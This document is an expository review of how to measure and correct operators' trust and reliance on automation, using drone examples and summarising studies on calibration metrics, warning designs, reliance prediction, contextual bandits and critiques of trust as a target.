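Operators who have finished a course, carry the right card and have a good display can still rely on the automation equally in every condition. To detect this, evaluators have to measure trust and reliance separately in each condition and compare them with what the automation can do there. Software can make a similar comparison during a task and prompt the operator if reliance and capability seem mismatched.

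### Comparing trust with reliability

The basic measure in each condition is the success rate the operator expects minus the automation's tested reliability. A positive difference means overtrust and a negative one means distrust.

Averaging the gaps can hide them. The camera drone in the earlier example was right 98% of the time over textured ground and 58% over featureless ground, so the operator who expected 90% everywhere had gaps of −8 and +32 points. With 80% of flights over textured ground, these cancel to a mean signed gap of 0. The mean absolute gap ignores the signs:

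0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.128.

This operator's trust is typically wrong by about 13 points, but the signed average does not show this. The signed gap is still worth reporting because it shows whether an operator tends to trust too much or too little.

Resolution needs its own measure, the slope of trust against reliability. With two conditions, this is the difference in trust divided by the difference in reliability. With more, it is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. A slope of 1 means trust changes as much as reliability does, and a slope of 0 means trust doesn't change. The table compares four hypothetical operators of the same drone.

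| Operator | Trust, textured | Trust, featureless | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 12.8 points | 0 |
| B | 95% | 80% | +2.0 points | 6.8 points | 0.38 |
| C | 88% | 48% | −10.0 points | 10.0 points | 1 |
| D | 97% | 60% | −0.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.93 |

A and C have similar absolute gaps but need different help. A has to learn that the surface matters. C already knows this and only needs to learn that the drone is better on both surfaces than C thinks.

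Any report should list the gap for each scenario alongside the three summary figures, because the summaries can hide large errors under a particular condition. For the trainee in the sample exercise, the seven scenarios with a tested reliability give a mean signed gap of −2 points, a mean absolute gap of 10 points and a slope of 0.57, which looks like moderately good judgement. However, the two scenarios with a smudged lens had gaps of −22 and +25 points.

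### Scoring what operators do

Once planners have used the expected-loss rule to find the best option in each condition, they can score reliance in a similar way. They can measure correct reliance, which is how often the operator relies on the automation when the rule favours relying on it, and correct refusal, which is how often the operator takes over or doesn't use it when the rule favours doing so.

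Suppose an operator makes 80 flights over gravel, where the rule favours relying on the drone, and 20 over snow, where it favours flying by hand. The operator relies on the drone on 72 of the gravel flights (90% correct reliance) and takes over on 6 of the snow flights (30% correct refusal). Overall, the operator made the right choice on 78% of flights, but someone who never took over would score 80%. Because the refusal figure is based on only 20 flights, the operator's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

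As in training, reviewers should judge each choice by the conditions, not the result. Some wrong choices are much worse than others. In the earlier landing example, monitoring the automation added 0.15 points of expected loss compared with flying by hand, while leaving it unmonitored added 0.70. Adding up this excess loss over all flights gives a better idea of the danger than counting mistakes.

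The last measure is the delay between a change in conditions and the operator's response. Suppose a pilot crosses from gravel to snow 12 times in a simulator. The pilot takes over before the edge on five crossings, about ten seconds after it on four, and never on three. An average delay that leaves out the three crossings with no takeover would make the pilot look much safer than they were, so reviewers should also report how often the operator didn't respond. They should count takeovers when nothing had changed, because an operator who switches constantly will seem to respond quickly to every change. They should report crossings back to gravel separately, since an operator may be quick to take over and slow to hand back.

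### Ways of observing trust

Trust is harder to observe than reliance. Researchers use four main kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it records | Main weakness | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Stated trust, usually after a session | Blurs conditions together unless people answer for each one | Before and after training |
| Continuous rating | Stated trust during the task | Interrupts the work | Simulators |
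| Behaviour | Relying, checking or taking over | Doesn't show the reason | Flight logs |
| Physiological signals | Gaze, heart rate or brain activity | Needs equipment and is hard to interpret | Research |

Measuring physiological signals doesn't interrupt the user, but the signals are ambiguous. *CRiDiT* gives the example of heart rate, which reflects stress but not necessarily trust. A pilot's heart may beat faster during a difficult landing, however much the pilot trusts the autopilot.

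One way to reduce interruptions is to ask for trust ratings less often and estimate trust in between. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 51 people supervising a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Their model lets trust respond differently to good and poor performance, and takes a new reading only when trust has moved far enough from the last one. They also grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways, so that software could assign a new supervisor to a group instead of learning that person's habits from scratch.

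Software can also infer trust from behaviour alone. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves, and could either let it try or interrupt and do the job themselves. A model treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it from these choices, the difficulty of each task and the previous result. The estimates corresponded to the trust people reported.

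A single choice reveals much less. In that experiment, the team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, and gained nothing if the supervisor interrupted. If the supervisor thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p*, letting it try is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 4 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above about 57%. So if the supervisor was trying to maximize the team's points, an interruption suggests only that their estimate was below about 57%.

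Asking operators whether their trust is well calibrated can't replace any of these methods. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used people's own judgement of their calibration because the study had no measurements of system performance, and acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence. Walker and colleagues argue that assessing the balance between trust and capability can give more insight into why people use automation than measuring that balance objectively. That may be true for understanding drivers, but such an assessment isn't enough for a safety check, because the operator who expects 90% everywhere could sincerely report being well calibrated.

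### Correcting over-trust during a task

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, developed a method that infers trust from behaviour and gives a warning only when trust seems wrong. It uses four probabilities:

- *R*, that the machine will succeed
- *T*, the person's estimate of *R*
- *M*, that the person would succeed by hand
- *S*, the person's estimate of *M*, or self-confidence.

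Over-trust means that *T* > *S* while *M* > *R*, so the person thinks the machine would do better when in fact the person would. Under-trust means that *T* < *S* while *M* < *R*. These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. In the earlier fog example, a pilot who expects the automation to succeed 95% of the time instead of 85% has too much trust in the ordinary sense, but the method does not flag this because the automation still does better than the pilot would.

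The software can't observe *T* or *S*, so when the person chooses the machine, it infers that *T* is greater than *S*. The only other information it needs is whether the machine or the person is actually better in the current conditions. In the tested version, the warning appears when, in at least two of the last three tasks, someone has chosen the machine even though it was worse.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes, either by looking at a picture themselves or by using the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the automatic inspection's reliability fell to 50%. The researchers told participants that people were right 75% of the time on average, and an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

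One group received no warnings. The others received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows how often each group inspected by hand at the first six checkpoints and at checkpoints 10 to 15, during the storm. Sensitivity measures how well the answers distinguished damaged from undamaged road, and a score of 0 means no better than guessing.

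| Warning | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | Sensitivity in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 |

Without a warning, people barely changed their behaviour, although they could see and hear the storm and the indicator showed the fall in reliability. All four warnings increased manual inspection, but during the storm only the written message raised it clearly above the rate without a warning. It was also the only warning that clearly improved sensitivity. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the choice people had to make, while the other warnings only signalled that something was wrong.

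During the storm, 72% of answers were correct with the message and 60% without a warning, but the differences among the five groups weren't statistically significant. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so even the group with the message relied on the drone too often.

The result seems to conflict with the icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a continuous display of confidence helped pilots. But those pilots were instructors handling a hazard they understood, while the drone study's participants came from an online panel and had only a few minutes to learn what the indicator meant. The online participants may also have had a reason to keep using the drone, since the researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, 40 more than the time limit. A rule that compares only success rates will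 classify a deliberate attempt to save time as over-trust. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying *M* by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task by hand, but they haven't tested this.

It is also unclear whether the message changed people's trust or just told them what to do. The warning came immediately after the choice, so it could affect only later inspections. That is acceptable for potholes, but on other tasks a drone pilot may not get a second choice. The storm lasted until the end, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would rely on the drone again in good weather. The results exclude 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew off the route and ran out of time.

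In a second drone experiment, with 70 people, a simple warning significantly improved trust calibration in cases of both under-trust and over-trust, according to the abstract of *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*.

### Predicting whether a warning will help

In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) object that counting wrong choices doesn't account for what people have learned about different tasks. Someone who has just seen a machine fail on one kind of picture will probably trust it less on similar pictures, but not on others.

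One system predicts how likely a person is to give the next task to a machine, with and without seeing the machine's confidence. It compares each prediction with the machine's chance of success, and shows the confidence figure only if that should bring the person's likelihood of using the machine closer to its chance of success by a set amount.

The researchers tested the method on distorted text like the kind websites use to tell people from programs. Each person handled 60 pictures, about half of which the machine could read. When software showed confidence at random, people made worse choices as it showed less. When the prediction model decided when to show confidence, showing less made little difference to the 52 participants' choices. The model had learned from 151 other people, and it predicted individual choices correctly about 82% of the time. The people who saw random displays came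 from that earlier group, so the comparison is weaker than if the researchers had assigned everyone at random.

Matching the rate of reliance to the machine's chance of success is also the wrong target. If the machine has a 70% chance of success and the person has a 50% chance, the person should use the machine every time, not 70% of the time. Following an 80% reliable aid on a random 80% of occasions is the same mistake. It probably did little harm here, because the machine's chance of success was usually close to either 0% or 100%. It could do more harm with a drone that is right 70% of the time over thin grass.

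### Learning from results when to follow advice

Both methods need an estimate of the machine's reliability in advance. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes using the results of earlier decisions to learn when to follow advice. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and learns which option earns the highest reward in which circumstances. Here the circumstances include the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the machine. The algorithm estimates the best answer, then labels each opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate and one not to trust if it doesn't.

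They measure miscalibration by the reward it loses. The "trust calibration distance" is

*D* = *G* − *g*,

where *G* is the total reward for the best possible decisions and *g* is what the team actually earned.

They tried three versions of the algorithm on recorded decisions from earlier studies of speed dating, defendants awaiting trial and bowel growths. In the bowel study, 21 doctors diagnosed growths from videos, first alone and then with an AI's opinion. The doctors gained a point for each correct diagnosis and lost a point for each wrong one.

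| | Points out of 8,619 | Diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 5,229 | 80% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 87% |
| Doctors with AI | 5,979 | 85% |
| Best bandit algorithm | 7,858 | 96% |

The doctors improved with the AI's help but did slightly worse than they would have by always following it. Henrique and Santos report gains of 10% to 38% across the three datasets. Their tables show larger gains of roughly 14% to 51% over the human–AI teams, so the reported range seems closer to a comparison with the AI alone.

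These gains may not carry over to a live task. Nobody saw the algorithm's advice while making a decision, so it is unknown whether people would have followed it. A different version did best on each set of data, and using the wrong version could lower scores. In one part of the dating study, the wrong version scored 960 points where the human–AI teams had scored 1,537. The bowel data contain 8,619 diagnoses of 504 growths, so each growth appears about 17 times on average. The algorithm may have done well partly because it had already received results for the same growth.

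The method also assumes that the correct answer arrives straight after each decision, which drone operators can't count on.

The distance *D* measures more than miscalibrated trust. Even an operator who follows the best possible rule will lose the 2% of gravel flights on which the drone fails, because nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so *D* cannot be reduced to zero. Excess loss under the expected-loss rule is more useful for judging operators because it compares them more fairly, with the best result anyone could achieve using the information available at the time.

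### When trust and reliability are both estimates

All these methods compare one estimate with another. *CRiDiT* shows how that comparison can go wrong. It describes a chatbot built to test this kind of correction. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps in total. The software kept scores from 0 to 1 for the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the two differed by more than a set threshold, it displayed a warning, and a hidden researcher could also change the instructions sent to the chatbot.

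In 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot's performance got worse, the person's trust score didn't change. People may have missed the flaws or not minded them. But a researcher scored the chatbot's trustworthiness by judging how serious each flaw was, not by measuring the answers. About 85% of the weight in the trust score came from whether the person accepted the answer, so it was closer to a measure of reliance than of trust.

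The starting scores were wrong too. The software set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. People's initial trust averaged 0.658, so the software classified all 15 as under-trusting before they had asked anything. Using a general score this way is the same mistake as filling an empty row of a reliability table with the overall average.

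The thresholds didn't adjust for risk as intended. The legal threshold was the strictest, at 0.06, compared with 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring. Yet the gap passed the threshold on only 64% of legal steps, versus 82% of financial steps and 69% of hiring steps, because the gaps in the legal tasks happened to be smaller. A warning based on whether the best action has changed would avoid this problem, because its rule already includes the stakes.

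When the trust score was too high, a warning alone left it unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases, while adding an explanation did so in one in four. The result for corrections was partly built in, because the software counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness. Still, improving the automation can also close the gap. For example, it is better to clean a drone's lens than to keep warning the operator that it is dirty.

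The timing of the records also created a false delay. The software updated the chatbot's score before the person had seen the answer, but updated the trust score only after the person had rated it. As a result, a person who noticed a flaw immediately would still appear to over-trust the chatbot for one step.

Some arithmetic shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose testers have seen the drone navigate correctly on 29 of 50 flights over snow, or 58%. The standard error of that figure, which is the typical size of its random error, is about 7 points. If the estimate of the operator's trust has a standard error of 5 points, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

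√(7² + 5²) ≈ 8.6 points.

A measured gap has to be larger than about 17 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Random errors also can't cancel in the absolute gap, so even an operator whose trust was exactly right would show an absolute gap of about 7 points on average. Reviewers who find an absolute gap of 7 points over snow should therefore collect more flights before sending anyone for retraining.

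Errors in the reliability estimate can also make a correction dangerous. Suppose the operator sees the drone drifting with the leaves on a pond and takes over. The drone's software rates its navigation as excellent, so a correction system classifies the takeover as under-trust and prompts the operator to return to automatic flight. A wrong warning about under-trust could lead to the loss of the drone, while a wrong warning about over-trust usually causes only a needless takeover. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence before encouraging reliance than before discouraging it, at least where the operator can fly safely by hand.

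### Does better calibration improve performance?

The usual reason for improving calibration is to improve performance. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether the two are related on a task with an automated aid, and found only a weak relationship.

The link can be weak because trust affects performance only when it changes what the operator does. If operators A and D from the table above both require 50% confidence before relying on the drone, they will both rely on it everywhere and have the same failures, even though D's trust is much better calibrated. If they both require 85%, only D will take manual control over snow, and D will do better only if D can fly well by hand. The link can therefore be weak overall but strong in the few conditions where trust is close to the operator's threshold.

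The difference between trust and self-confidence may be a better guide to performance. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted the system more than themselves improved more with its help (a moderate correlation of 0.32). Even people who said they trusted it did worse than the system alone. But the system's reliability was high throughout, so more trust was nearly always better, and the experiment doesn't show that people who adjust their trust as conditions change perform better.

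There is little evidence about what people do after an AI system gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced errors and measured the response. In that study, people's reliance fell after the errors, but less than their reported trust did. None of the six studies formally analysed whether trust matched performance over time.

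Six studies from a search of one database can't show how common such measurements are across the field, and several earlier automation experiments did change reliability partway through. But the review gives a good reason not to treat a fall in stated trust as proof that a correction has worked. Fike and colleagues still want designers to aim for calibration rather than maximum trust, and to check it by observing behaviour.

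### Objections to trust as the target

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to too many kinds of decision. Benk and Sokol accept it for "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes. They object to its use in "large-world" problems, where people may not know what could happen, which options they have or even what they want.

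In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was justified, but the shortest path was the wrong thing to look for. Waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience might have been better.

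They also point out that calibration requires a correct answer to judge the machine against, and many decisions don't have one. The machine may also change what the person wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. And relying on a machine is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a rule or proceed in small steps, as a drone pilot might by flying slowly to the edge of a snowfield and checking the camera picture before going on.

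Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the individual functions of an aircraft. A drone either held its position to within a metre or it didn't, and testers can measure how often it does so over gravel. The criticism applies more to the mission as a whole, because an operator may trust every function of a search drone exactly as much as its reliability warrants and still be searching the wrong valley. It also applies to untested conditions, where nobody can calculate the gap between trust and reliability.

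One reply is to define the decision more carefully. Benk and Sokol discuss a framework by Guo and colleagues that measures reliance against the best decision a rational person could make, given known gains and losses. They answer that such a framework works only once someone has settled the options and goals, which is often the hardest part. The expected-loss rule has the same limit, because it can compare only the options a planner has thought of. Judging how well people framed the decision would help, though Benk and Sokol acknowledge that few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, however sound the reasoning.

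Another reply is to target reliance instead of trust. Fukuchi and Yamada concentrate on reliance because it is directly observable, while trust is a psychological state that researchers have to infer. Reliance is also the more direct cause of harm, since a drone may crash because its operator left it alone over snow, but not merely because the operator had a mistaken opinion of it. Correct reliance and correct refusal in each condition are better criteria for deciding whether a crew is ready to fly than a score on a trust questionnaire.

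Trust is still worth measuring because it helps explain the behaviour. Two operators may both let the drone navigate by itself over snow, one because she believes it navigates well there and the other because he is busy watching three others. Teaching her how the drone performs over snow could help, but he needs fewer drones to watch.
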